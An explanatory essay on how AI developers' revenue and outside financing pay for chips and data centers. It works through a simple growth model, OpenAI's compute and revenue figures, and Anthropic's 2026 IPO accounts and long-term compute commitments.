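# How AI revenue and investment fund the growth of computing power

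## What is the loop between AI revenue and computing power?

In the revenue loop, AI companies spend the revenue from their products, along with investors' money, on chips and data centers. The added computing power yields better models, which bring in more sales.

AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic are at the center of the cycle. They train the most capable models, known as frontier models. Computing power, or compute, is the capacity of the chips that train and run the models. Engineers measure it by the number of chips, the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) or the electric power the chips draw. A one-gigawatt data center draws roughly as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces.

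If each turn of the cycle is bigger than the last, AI could improve faster and faster for ordinary commercial reasons, even if AI systems did none of the research themselves. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, describes the company's business as much the same cycle, in which compute leads to stronger models, stronger models to wider adoption, and adoption to revenue that funds the next round of compute. By her figures, OpenAI's compute grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025, while its annualized revenue grew from $2 billion to more than $20 billion. Friar has an interest in promoting this account, and the fact that compute and revenue grew together doesn't establish which drove the other.

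### The four steps

AI developers earn revenue mainly from subscriptions and usage fees. Businesses often pay by the token, a small piece of text or code that a model reads or writes. Some of this revenue comes through cloud companies, which resell the models to their own customers.

Developers then need financing, because sales alone rarely pay for the next round of compute. They sell shares, borrow, and sign long contracts that other companies can borrow against. The research institute Epoch AI estimates in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) that the largest developers' plans will cost tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, far more than their current profits.

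The money then goes into chips and data centers. The biggest buyers are hyperscalers, the handful of companies (including Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta) that own the largest data centers. AI developers rent much of their capacity from companies like these. Spending on AI equipment and buildings is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. As the title suggests, most of the resulting capacity probably doesn't go to frontier developers, so the $1 trillion figure overstates what they get from the loop.

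The last step is the better model. A model that gets more compute in training can usually do more, a regularity that researchers call a scaling law. Better algorithms help as well, since an improved training method gets a stronger model out of the same chips. To put both on one scale, forecasters multiply compute by the efficiency of the algorithms that run on it, and call the product effective compute. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy breaks it down for the largest training run:

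effective compute = software efficiency × operations per dollar × dollars spent

Suppose that in one year algorithms become twice as efficient, chips deliver 1.3 times as many operations per dollar, and the developer doubles its budget. Effective compute then rises by a factor of 2 × 1.3 × 2, or 5.2. Revenue contributes most directly by funding the budget, though some of that money also pays for research that improves the algorithms and the chips.

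### One customer's dollar

A software firm might pay Anthropic one dollar to have Claude, Anthropic's model, write some code. Anthropic's accounts, published in October 2026 ahead of a stock-market listing, show roughly where such a dollar went in the first half of the year. Based on the figures in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic spent about 15 cents on running Claude for paying customers and about 19 cents on marketing and partners' fees. It spent at least 36 cents on training, research and its own use of Claude. Salaries and other costs came to about four cents more than what was left, so the company made an operating loss.

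So about half the dollar goes to the companies that supply compute. A cloud company such as Amazon or Google receives its share as rent. It uses the rent to pay for electricity and staff, repay whoever financed the building, and recover what it spent on chips from a maker such as Nvidia. The chip maker puts part of its income into designing the next chip. The new chips go into a new data center, where Anthropic rents them to train its next model. If that model can handle bigger jobs, the software firm may spend two dollars the following year. Amazon and Google are also investors in Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build*, so money that a cloud company earns can go straight back to the developer as investment.

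Although the money moves in that order, the events happen in nearly the reverse order. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so the chips that generated the customer's code were probably on order long before the customer asked for it. The customer's dollar mostly pays for machines that already exist. It helps fund the next machines indirectly, because lenders and shareholders see growing sales and finance a larger order than those sales could pay for. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt to a building program that Anthropic announced when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion.

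Developers that order computing capacity ahead of time have to guess how much they will need. Buying too much erodes their profit margins, and buying too little forces them to turn customers away, as Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes.

### Terms that are easy to confuse

Training builds a model, and inference runs it for customers or the developer's own staff. If a developer spends $100 million to train a model and one cent of compute on each answer, a million answers cost $10,000 and ten million cost $100,000, while the training bill stays at $100 million. For most software, such as a spreadsheet program, an extra user costs the maker next to nothing. With AI, ten times heavier use costs the provider roughly ten times as much, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*. Many chips can do both training and inference, so a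 developer short of capacity has to choose between serving current customers and training its next model. Recent models also solve harder problems when they use more compute during inference.

Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment, as distinct from the yearly cost of renting them. Suppose a cloud company spends $5 billion in 2026 on a data center and its chips, and a developer rents the whole site for $1.3 billion a year over five years. The cloud company reports $5 billion of capex in 2026. The developer reports a compute cost of $1.3 billion a year and pays $6.5 billion by the end of the lease. The extra $1.5 billion has to cover interest, electricity and the owner's profit. Adding the capex to the rent counts the same machines twice. Comparing one year's capex with one year's AI sales is also misleading, because the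 owner has several years to recover what it spent on the machines. The developer's contract to buy capacity in future years is called a compute commitment. Often the developer must pay whether or not it uses the capacity.

Run rate is the revenue of a recent month or quarter, scaled up to a full year. Booked revenue is what the company earned over the year. If a company sells $100 million in January and its monthly sales rise by $20 million each month, it sells $320 million in December. Its run rate is then $3.84 billion, but its booked revenue for the year is only $2.52 billion. The two figures can differ widely when a company grows fast. Anthropic booked $4.6 billion in 2025 and finished the year with a run rate of about $9 billion. Friar's revenue figures for OpenAI are run rates.

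### Two claims about what speeds AI up

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that economic returns will accelerate AI progress. The United States spends about 20 times as much on labor in general as on labor in research and development, so AI systems that can do the work of shop staff, estate agents or IT support have a far larger market than systems that only do research. Broad automation, the use of AI for tasks across the whole economy, increases output that can be reinvested, including in more compute, which widens the range of tasks that AI can do. On this account, AI improves mainly because companies build more computing infrastructure, and the public sees the change coming because AI disrupts many ordinary jobs before it transforms science or growth.

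The rival claim is that the acceleration will come from automated AI research. In this research loop, AI systems take over the work of AI researchers and find better algorithms. Those algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, who find further improvements. In its purest form, a "software-only singularity", the loop sustains itself on a fixed stock of compute. In his report, Davidson expected fast progress because AI that matched human professionals at mental work would multiply the effort going into AI software more than tenfold, and he thought algorithms were already doubling in efficiency about once a year. His best guess was that superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly all mental tasks, would follow within a year. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D?*, a response to Erdil and Barnett, describes the familiar version of the story as an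 intelligence explosion followed by an industrial one.

### Where the economic claim comes from

Its older root is growth economics. In the standard models, people consume part of what the economy produces and invest the remainder in capital (machines, buildings, equipment), which raises output and leaves more to invest. What holds this process back is labor. A simple version of the arithmetic is

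output = capital^0.4 × labor^0.6

where the 0.6 is close to the figure Erdil and Barnett use for the United States. Double the capital while the number of workers stays the same, and output rises by only 32 percent, because each worker now has more machines than they can make good use of. Double both, and output doubles. Investment cannot produce more workers, or not quickly, but it can produce more chips. If AI on those chips can do the workers' tasks, reinvested output expands both inputs at once and the old brake comes off. That alone gives steady growth. For growth to accelerate, productivity has to rise as the economy gets larger, for instance through experience on the job or through research. Many growth models give 20 percent a year or more once AI can do every task, according to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*. *GATE* (2025), Epoch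 AI's model of AI automation and the world economy, belongs to this line of work.

The newer source is a set of forecasts from the early 2020s that tried to date the arrival of very capable AI. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy estimated how much compute such a system would need and when somebody could afford it. According to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, that date depended on hardware prices, algorithmic efficiency and developers' willingness to spend.

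Davidson added a moment when investors and companies "wake up" to what AI is worth, which he set at the point where AI could readily automate about 6 percent of mental tasks, weighted by economic value. After that, the share of the world's AI compute that goes into the largest training run roughly triples each year until it reaches a ceiling, and worldwide spending on compute doubles about every three years. He capped the cost of a single run at around 1 percent of gross world product (GWP), the world economy's total annual output. Both claims can be true in his model because AI also speeds up research in it.

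Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a look back at both reports, finds that Cotra and Davidson came close on willingness to spend and the price of compute. But they greatly underestimated algorithmic progress, which was about 200 percent a year rather than the 30 percent they expected. Getting spending roughly right is only weak evidence for the revenue loop, because Davidson estimated how fast budgets would grow without modeling in detail where the money would come from. He wrote that it might come from reinvested sales or from outside investors impressed by demonstrations.

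### What the loop needs in order to keep turning

The loop works only if more compute raises sales, either through better models or through the capacity to serve more customers. Falling prices make this harder. Friar reported in OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) that the company cut the price of one of its models, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 80 percent in July 2026. OpenAI now has to sell five times as many of that model's tokens to earn the same revenue. Friar argues that cheaper AI makes more tasks worth giving to it. That may well be right, but the loop depends on how much demand actually grows.

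Developers also have to pay for the compute on time, with money from sales or investors. Payments under a compute commitment can fall due before the revenue meant to cover them arrives. Investors can cover the difference as long as they expect the revenue to come. If they stop expecting it, developers have to order less compute, which leaves less for the next model.

Finally, companies have to turn the money into working capacity. A data center needs chips, memory, electric power and fast connections between the machines, and according to teaching material from Stanford, usable compute grows only as fast as the scarcest of these. A company that wants twice the capacity next year has to outbid others for the same chips, grid connections and electricians, so it pays more per unit than if it expanded more slowly. Economists call the extra expense an adjustment cost. Where it is steep, a company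 that doubles its budget gets much less than twice the compute.

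## Does more computing power bring in more revenue?

The speed of the loop depends largely on how much a developer's revenue rises when it adds compute. If doubling its compute also doubles its revenue, the developer can afford twice as many new chips. But if revenue rises by only 10%, the developer has twice as many chips to replace and little extra money to pay for them.

### A minimal model of the loop

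Two equations are enough to work through these possibilities. The first gives revenue, and the second gives the change in compute over time:

R = aC^β

dC/dt = p(sR + F) − δC

In the equation R = aC^β, C is the developer's installed compute and R is its yearly revenue. The exponent β measures how strongly revenue responds to compute. Doubling compute doubles revenue if β is 1, but raises it by only 41 percent if β is 0.5. The factor a covers everything else that affects revenue, including better algorithms, new products and wider adoption.

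In the second equation, the developer spends a share s of its revenue on new compute and adds outside finance F from investors and lenders. Each dollar buys p units of compute. The developer retires a fraction δ of its chips each year because they fail or newer chips are cheaper to run. For simplicity, rented chips count as bought.

Suppose a developer has no outside finance, its sales pay for enough new chips each year to add 50 percent to its installed compute, and it retires 20 percent. Its compute then grows by 30 percent a year. Now suppose it has ten times as much compute and nothing else has changed. If β is 0.5, its revenue is only 3.2 times higher, which pays for new chips equal to 16 percent of its installed compute. That is less than the 20 percent it retires, so its compute shrinks. If β is 1, revenue is ten times higher and compute still grows by 30 percent. If β is 1.2, revenue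 is almost 16 times higher and compute grows by 59 percent.

The general result comes from setting F to zero and dividing the second equation by C:

growth of C = psaC^(β−1) − δ

When β is below 1, the exponent β − 1 is negative, so the first term gets smaller as C gets larger. Growth slows until improvements in p and a just offset the effect of the larger C. At that point the first term is constant, which requires

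growth of p + growth of a + (β − 1) × growth of C = 0

and therefore

growth of C = (growth of p + growth of a) / (1 − β)

If chips deliver 20 percent more compute per dollar each year, a grows by 10 percent and β is 0.5, compute settles at 30 / 0.5, or 60 percent a year. Revenue grows by 40 percent, and cheaper compute supplies the other 20. (These are continuously compounded rates. If 20 and 10 percent are year-on-year increases, compute grows by 74 percent.)

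Neither s nor δ appears in the formula, so neither affects long-run growth. In this example, a developer that doubles the share of revenue it spends on compute eventually has four times as much compute as it would have had otherwise, but its compute grows no faster in the long run. β matters far more. With the same improvements in p and a, growth is 150 percent a year when β is 0.8 and 300 percent when β is 0.9.

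When β is above 1, a larger C raises the growth rate. If sales more than cover the cost of replacing old chips, growth accelerates even if p and a never improve. The equations then give infinite compute at a finite date, so they must stop holding before that, when the developer runs out of chips, electricity or customers. If sales don't cover replacement and nothing else improves, compute shrinks faster and faster.

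Outside funding can keep compute growing quickly for years even when β is low. In the 60 percent example, revenue grows by 40 percent a year. If investors increased their funding by 60 percent a year, compute would eventually grow by 80 percent a year for as long as they kept doing so. Fast growth in compute is therefore weak evidence that revenue could sustain it.

### OpenAI's compute and revenue

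OpenAI is the only large developer with both compute and revenue figures for the same several years. Friar gives its capacity in gigawatts and its annualized revenue, and the last row below shows the ratio of the two.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power capacity (gigawatts) | 0.2 | 0.6 | about 1.9 |
| Annualized revenue | $2 billion | $6 billion | over $20 billion |
| Revenue per gigawatt | $10 billion | $10 billion | about $10.5 billion |

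Between 2023 and 2025, compute grew 9.5-fold and revenue about tenfold. If a had stayed constant, β would be

ln(10) / ln(9.5) ≈ 1.02

β seems to be close to 1, the point where growth starts to feed on itself, but the figures are too rough to tell whether it is above or below. The 2023 capacity of 0.2 gigawatts is rounded, and β would fall to about 0.91 if the true figure were 0.15 or rise to about 1.14 if it were 0.25. Booked revenue gives a slightly higher β than the run rates do. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026), OpenAI booked $3.7 billion in 2024 and $13.07 billion in 2025, which implies a β of about 1.09 for that year.

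Measuring compute in gigawatts also understates its growth, because newer chips do more arithmetic with the same power. If each watt delivered twice as many operations in 2025 as in 2023, OpenAI's compute grew 19-fold and β drops to 0.78.

### Why the two can rise together

The bigger problem is that *a* didn't stay constant. OpenAI's algorithms improved between 2023 and 2025, and far more people learned what to use ChatGPT for. If the true β is 0.5, the 9.5-fold increase in compute roughly tripled revenue and everything else tripled it again, so *a* grew by about 80 percent a year. The three years of data fit this account as well as they fit a β of 1.02, but the two lead to different forecasts. With a β of 0.5, growth in compute falls to 40 percent a year if *a* stops growing and chips keep improving by 20 percent a year.

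Friar's later posts give several examples of *a* rising without new chips. In July 2026 she reported that one of OpenAI's models, GPT-5.6 Sol, had helped engineers cut the cost of serving customers by 20 percent, so the same budget could serve 25 percent more use. Changing how the surrounding software manages what the model keeps from earlier steps raised its score on a public set of reasoning puzzles from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, with no change to the model itself. She also wrote in OpenAI's July post that people send about 50 percent more messages a day six months after signing up. Some of that growth would have come even if OpenAI had stopped expanding, as long as it had the capacity to answer the extra messages.

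Compute also contributes to a, because researchers use it to test better algorithms. Holding a constant would leave out that part of compute's effect.

Causation also runs from revenue to compute. Suppose OpenAI rents a gigawatt for every $10 billion of annual sales it expects. If its forecasts are about right, compute and revenue will rise in proportion and β will come out at 1, however much the chips contribute to sales. Friar describes something close to this when she writes that OpenAI commits capital in tranches "against real demand signals". A better test would use a change in compute unrelated to demand, such as a developer's data center opening a year late because of a grid connection problem. Comparing that developer's sales with those of similar developers whose sites opened on time would show how much revenue the missing compute would have brought in.

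Anthropic's accounts show how unstable the simple calculation is. In the first half of 2026, its compute bill was 3.8 times as high as a year earlier, and its revenue was 14 times as high. The same formula gives a β of almost 2, although spending is only a rough stand-in for capacity. Anthropic explains in its filing that its compute base "did not fluctuate with in-period demand", because it had bought the capacity long before. When demand surged, revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Over that period, sales depended much more on demand for Claude than on how fast Anthropic added chips.

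Earlier spending on compute may have created that demand. More than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Customers move quickly to the newest model, so this quarter's sales depend partly on compute the company used for training months earlier. Comparing compute and revenue in the same year misses that delay.

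A new model can also disappoint customers. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly 50 percent to $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, after it released new models and cut prices. Annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of September and about the same at the end of November, nearly 20 percent below the company's internal outlook. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) reports that people familiar with the matter largely blamed the poor reception of OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2. The sources are anonymous, Reuters could not immediately verify the account, and two months is a short time. Still, customers' reactions to particular products seem to explain a big jump followed by a stall better than the gradual addition of data centers does.

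Competition can make β higher for a single company than for the industry. A developer with more compute than its rivals can build a better model and take their customers, but if all developers double their compute, they can't all gain customers from one another. The industry's β is the relevant one for whether total AI sales can pay for ever more compute.

### Customers that developers could not serve

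The best evidence that compute itself brings in sales comes from shortages. When customers are waiting, a developer can earn more as soon as it switches on more chips. Friar says she firmly believes that more compute would have brought OpenAI customers and revenue faster. She doesn't estimate how much faster, and she says that capacity sometimes exceeds use.

The evidence for Anthropic is more detailed. In its filing, the company describes a "compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute". Axios reported in April 2026 that paying customers were hitting usage limits and experiencing outages. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company had planned for roughly tenfold growth going into the first quarter and that demand was about eight times that, according to AI Productivity, citing CNBC.

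The shortage lasted into the autumn. Nick Patience, an analyst, cites a November survey by the research firm Futurum in which 62 percent of companies using Claude said that limits had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days. The figure was 37 percent for ChatGPT and 32 percent for Google's Gemini. These figures include companies that used up the allowance on their plan. Some of them may have chosen a cheap plan, so the survey may overstate the shortage of chips.

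Anthropic also agreed to pay extra for capacity in the third quarter, when it secured $5 billion of compute through short-term commitments that cost much more than multiyear contracts, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026). The company named this as a main cause of its operating loss that quarter. It presumably accepted the loss to get chips sooner because it expected them to be worth a lot, whether for serving customers or for research.

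Yet Anthropic used no more than 27 percent of its compute to serve customers in the first half of 2026. It kept most of the rest for training, research and its own use, giving up some immediate sales, presumably in the hope of earning more from better models later. The shortage therefore resulted partly from how Anthropic divided its compute.

While there is a queue, β may be close to 1, because 10 percent more capacity serves roughly 10 percent more paid use. Once the developer has served everyone in the queue, it has to find new uses or lower its prices. In *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, Friar (2026) argues that cheaper AI creates more demand and links this to the Jevons paradox, in which total use of something rises when it becomes more efficient. But as with the price cut on GPT-5.6 Luna, revenue grows only if the extra use more than makes up for the lower price.

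### Revenue per unit of capability

Another way to estimate the response is to compare revenue with what models can do. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, did this in August 2026 using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. It found that revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, so each point goes with about 17 percent more revenue. Epoch AI estimates that the best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, the relationship implies that revenue grows more than eightfold a year.

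The estimate fits the loop equation because the Project assumes that each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points. This makes revenue a power of effective compute, just as R is a power of C in the first equation. If a tenfold increase added 10 points, for example, revenue would rise 4.6-fold and the exponent would be 0.67. If it added 15 points, the exponent would be 1.

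The Project acknowledges that the calculation leaves out other causes of revenue growth, such as changes in profit margins or in the share of compute that serves customers. The relationship might also change at higher scores. Partly for these reasons, the Project's forecasters expect slower growth than a simple extrapolation would give. Their median forecast is fivefold to sevenfold growth a year, although Anthropic's annualized revenue had grown about tenfold a year for several years.

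The choice of company makes a large difference. OpenAI's annualized revenue grew about 3.3-fold in 2025, far less than the eightfold growth the relationship implies for a typical year. Anthropic's record fits much better, but it started from a smaller base and could grow by winning business from larger rivals. Tenfold growth per 15 points is probably too high for the industry as a whole.

### How quickly businesses adopt AI

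More capable models bring in revenue only when people find uses for them. American businesses have adopted AI steadily, but much more slowly than developers' sales have grown. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 17 and 20 percent of businesses used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026, and 20 to 23 percent expected to use it within six months.

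Those figures don't go back far. In November 2025 the Census Bureau stopped asking businesses about AI use in "producing goods or services" and began asking about its use in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that the share of businesses using AI, as measured by the old question, rose by 68 percent in the year to September 2025. The broader wording accounts for part of any jump between the old and new figures.

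Businesses have become fairly good at predicting their own adoption of AI. In late 2025, just over 20 percent expected to use it within six months, and just over 21 percent were using it by the second quarter of 2026. In 2023 they were too optimistic, expecting the share of businesses using AI to grow by more than 25 percent in six months when it grew by 14 percent, according to TechInformed (2026), which describes a working paper from the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis. The recent forecasts show no sign of a sudden rush of new users.

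Counting businesses understates how widely people use AI, because a small shop counts as much as a large bank. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18 percent of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32 percent when firms are weighted by number of employees. Allen cites a survey in which about 41 percent of individuals used generative AI for work in November 2025. Some workers evidently use it before their employer does, or without their employer knowing.

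New adopters can add only a limited amount to sales. If 20 percent of firms use AI now, the number using it can grow at most fivefold, and the firms already using it employ about a third of the workforce. Most of the growth in sales must therefore come from existing customers spending more. *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that customers who had been with Anthropic for a year were spending about nine times as much as before.

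Whether more computing power brings in more revenue should depend on whether AI makes customers more money, and the evidence so far is mixed. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), a survey with 1,719 responses from 97 countries, eight in ten respondents said AI had improved their own productivity. But the share who said it had contributed to their organization's operating profit was essentially the same as a year earlier. This comparison would not show growing gains at companies that already benefited, since a company whose gains went from tiny to large would count as a yes in both years. The answers are also based on employees' impressions rather than company accounts.

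One plausible explanation for the gap between personal and company gains is that an employee who finishes a report in half the time saves the company money only if it uses the extra time for something valuable or hires fewer people. Either change usually requires reorganizing work, which takes longer than buying a subscription. Companies still seem to be at an early stage in using AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. In McKinsey figures reported in IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, just 12 percent of respondents said their organization was scaling up agents in IT, 10 percent in software engineering and 3 percent in manufacturing.

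Most organizations in the survey plan to spend more on AI, although operating costs already limit its use at some of them, according to FM magazine's *Companies' financial value from AI holds firm in 2026* (2026). Some of the heaviest users have been limiting their engineers' AI spending, and Meta and Microsoft, both large Anthropic customers, have been pushing staff toward in-house tools, according to Hindustan Times' *Don't expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026). Customers can raise their AI budgets for a while because they expect future profits. If those profits don't come, developers will have to find other buyers for the compute they've already ordered.

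## Can AI developers pay for computing power from their sales?

Anthropic's sales now pay for nearly all the compute it uses, but would have to grow a good deal more to pay for the compute it has ordered. Anthropic is the first standalone frontier developer to publish its accounts, so it is the best example. The figures below come from press reports on Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed with the US securities regulator on October 26, and its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which added third-quarter results a week later.

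### Anthropic's accounts

| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute cost per dollar of revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | $7.33 billion | $1.60 | −$8.06 billion |
| First half of 2025 | $1.16 billion | $2.33 billion | $2.01 | −$2.14 billion |
| First half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | $8.95 billion | $0.55 | −$0.69 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.56 billion | about $5.6 billion | $0.48 | +$0.97 billion |
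| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | $9.9 billion | $0.58 | −$0.57 billion |

The operating result is revenue minus the cost of running the business. The full-year figures come from Dina's *'We must pay Google the difference'* (2026), which summarizes Reuters' reporting on a draft of the prospectus. The half-year figures come from The Indian Express (2026), and the third-quarter compute cost comes from The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). The second-quarter compute cost is an estimate, calculated as revenue divided by the $2.08 that Anthropic earned per dollar of compute. The interim statements are unaudited, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026).

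In the first half of 2025, Anthropic spent two dollars on compute for every dollar it earned. A year later it spent 55 cents, and in the second quarter it made its first operating profit.

The third quarter was less encouraging. Revenue rose by $5.4 billion from the previous quarter and the compute bill by about $4.3 billion, so each extra dollar of sales came with about 80 cents of extra compute spending. The figure was about 32 cents between the first and second quarters.

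Part of the reason is the $5 billion of expensive short-term capacity, which would be about half of the quarter's compute bill. Anthropic would have broken even if it had paid 12 percent less for this capacity. It also recorded $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Excluding those charges and employees' pay in shares, its operating margin was 15 percent, down from 19 percent in the second quarter, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Lower prices and contract discounts also reduced revenue by $600 million.

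Timing probably explains much of the swing. Because Anthropic orders most of its capacity far ahead, its sales per dollar of compute jumped when demand surged in the second quarter, then fell once it had to rent more at short notice. Anthropic expects to use more short-term compute in the near future and plans to replace it later with cheaper long-term capacity, including its own data centers. But according to Tom's Hardware, it also warns that new hardware may arrive before the revenue it is meant to support, so long-term orders can hurt margins too.

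### What the compute bill pays for

The compute line in Anthropic's accounts covers fees to cloud companies, rent and other costs of data centers, equipment leases and energy, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). It includes every use of the company's chips, which Anthropic treats as a single pool. Anthropic doesn't disclose how it divides them among training, research and customers.

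Tom's Hardware estimated the split from other lines in the accounts. Serving paying customers cost $1.02 billion in the first half of 2025 and $2.38 billion in the first half of 2026. After serving costs, Anthropic kept 12 cents of each dollar of sales in 2025 and 85 cents a year later. After also subtracting marketing and the fees it pays cloud companies that resell Claude, it kept 2 cents in 2025 and 66 cents a year later.

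So Anthropic doesn't lose money on each answer it sells. The chip shortage raises its 85-cent margin somewhat, since a company that can't serve everyone has less reason to cut prices. But prices could still fall a lot before Anthropic lost money on each answer.

Anthropic spent most of its compute money on training, research and its own use of Claude. Together these cost at least $5.93 billion in the first half of 2026, about five times as much as a year earlier. The accounts don't give separate figures for training finished models, running experiments and staff using Claude to write code.

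If Anthropic had spent nothing on this second group, its operating loss of $693 million would have been a profit of more than $5 billion. But most of its sales come from models less than six months old, so a company that stopped training new ones would probably lose many of its customers within a year. For a frontier developer, training is therefore closer to a running cost than to a one-off investment. The revenue loop depends on sales covering both groups of costs, and Anthropic's sales very nearly do.

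### Why the reported loss is so large

Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but an operating loss of $693 million. Most of the difference, $72.4 billion, comes from convertible notes and similar instruments. A convertible note is a loan that the investor can swap for shares.

Suppose an investor lends a company $1 billion and may swap the loan for 1 percent of its shares. If the company's value rises from $100 billion to $400 billion, the value of that stake rises from $1 billion to $4 billion. The company now owes the investor something worth $3 billion more, so accounting rules require it to record a $3 billion loss, even though it hasn't paid out any cash.

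The charge has therefore grown with Anthropic's valuation, from $1 billion in 2023 to $5.4 billion in 2024 and $34.3 billion in 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Anthropic's net loss in the first nine months of 2026 was $104 billion. Of this, $94.3 billion was the same kind of charge and $10.4 billion came mainly from accounting for financing deals with partners, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026).

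The charge reflects a real cost to shareholders, who own a smaller part of the company once the notes convert, but it doesn't reduce the money available for chips. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi argues that investors should treat the notes as already converted, and puts Anthropic's cash flow for the first half of 2026 at positive $3.9 billion.

Anthropic's cash and short-term investments support this reading. The company had raised $141.1 billion since its founding and still held about $132 billion at the end of September. It has used only about $9 billion of what it raised, even though its net losses since the start of 2025 total about $146 billion.

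### Capacity that Anthropic has already ordered

Anthropic has so much cash because it has promised to spend far more. The draft prospectus that Reuters saw in September listed at least $518 billion of spending with six partners over a decade. The New York Times found up to $807 billion in the public version, which appeared in October. In November, Anthropic put the total at $895.4 billion.

The September and October totals aren't directly comparable, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). The September figure is a minimum for a few large partners, while the October one adds payments that depend on how much capacity the suppliers deliver. But some of the growth is real, since Anthropic's minimum commitment to Google rose from $111.1 billion in the September draft to $114.5 billion in October and $121.3 billion in November.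 Even the latest total leaves out another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under deals with no fixed amount, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026).

Anthropic can get out of some of these contracts far more easily than others. The largest contracts with stated amounts are below, mostly from Tom's Hardware's list.

| Supplier | Amount | Runs until | Can Anthropic leave early? |
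|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion in rent, before interest | Five-year leases that start in stages from 2026 | Only on default |
| Google | About $121.3 billion | 2033 | Only if Google breaches the contract |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | 2036 | Only if Amazon breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | 2033 | Only if Microsoft breaches the contract or doesn't deliver |
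| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | 2033 | Only in limited cases, such as missed delivery targets |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | 2034 | Partly, if Lambda fails to secure a site in time |

The contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft require Anthropic to pay a minimum whether or not it uses the machines. "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference," the company writes in the draft. About 80 percent of the $518 billion was either covered by such minimums or could not be canceled.

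If a developer promises to buy $10 billion of compute in a year and its customers turn out to need only $7 billion of it, the developer still pays $10 billion, so each unit it uses costs 43 percent more than planned. Suppliers insist on such terms because they have to build the data centers first, and lenders want to know that somebody will pay for them.

Most of Anthropic's customers have not promised to spend a set amount. About 80 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay for what they use. Some large ones have agreed to a minimum, but others can use Claude less. The company's revenue could therefore drop within weeks, while its costs are fairly fixed.

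Anthropic has become less dependent on a few big customers. Its five largest supplied 36 percent of revenue in the first quarter of 2026 and 21 percent in the third, and the number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to more than 11,900. But between 5 and 7 percent of revenue in the first nine months of the year came from customers Anthropic later found to be breaking its rules. That is roughly $2 billion, more than its operating loss over the same period, and the company will lose some of this revenue as enforcement improves.

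### How much Anthropic has to sell

Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 came to $46 billion at an annual rate. The September total equals 11 years of sales at that pace, the October total 17 years and the November total 19. Comparing each year's payments with that year's sales is more useful than these ratios, because the payments stretch to 2045 and revenue has been growing quickly.

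The November filing gives enough detail for a rough schedule. Anthropic owes $69.8 billion within 12 months of the end of September 2026 and $447.5 billion in total by the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest falls between 2031 and 2045. Spreading the payments evenly within each period gives:

| Period | Committed payments | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $69.8 billion | $70 billion |
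| October 2027 to December 2030 | $378 billion | $116 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $448 billion | $30 billion |

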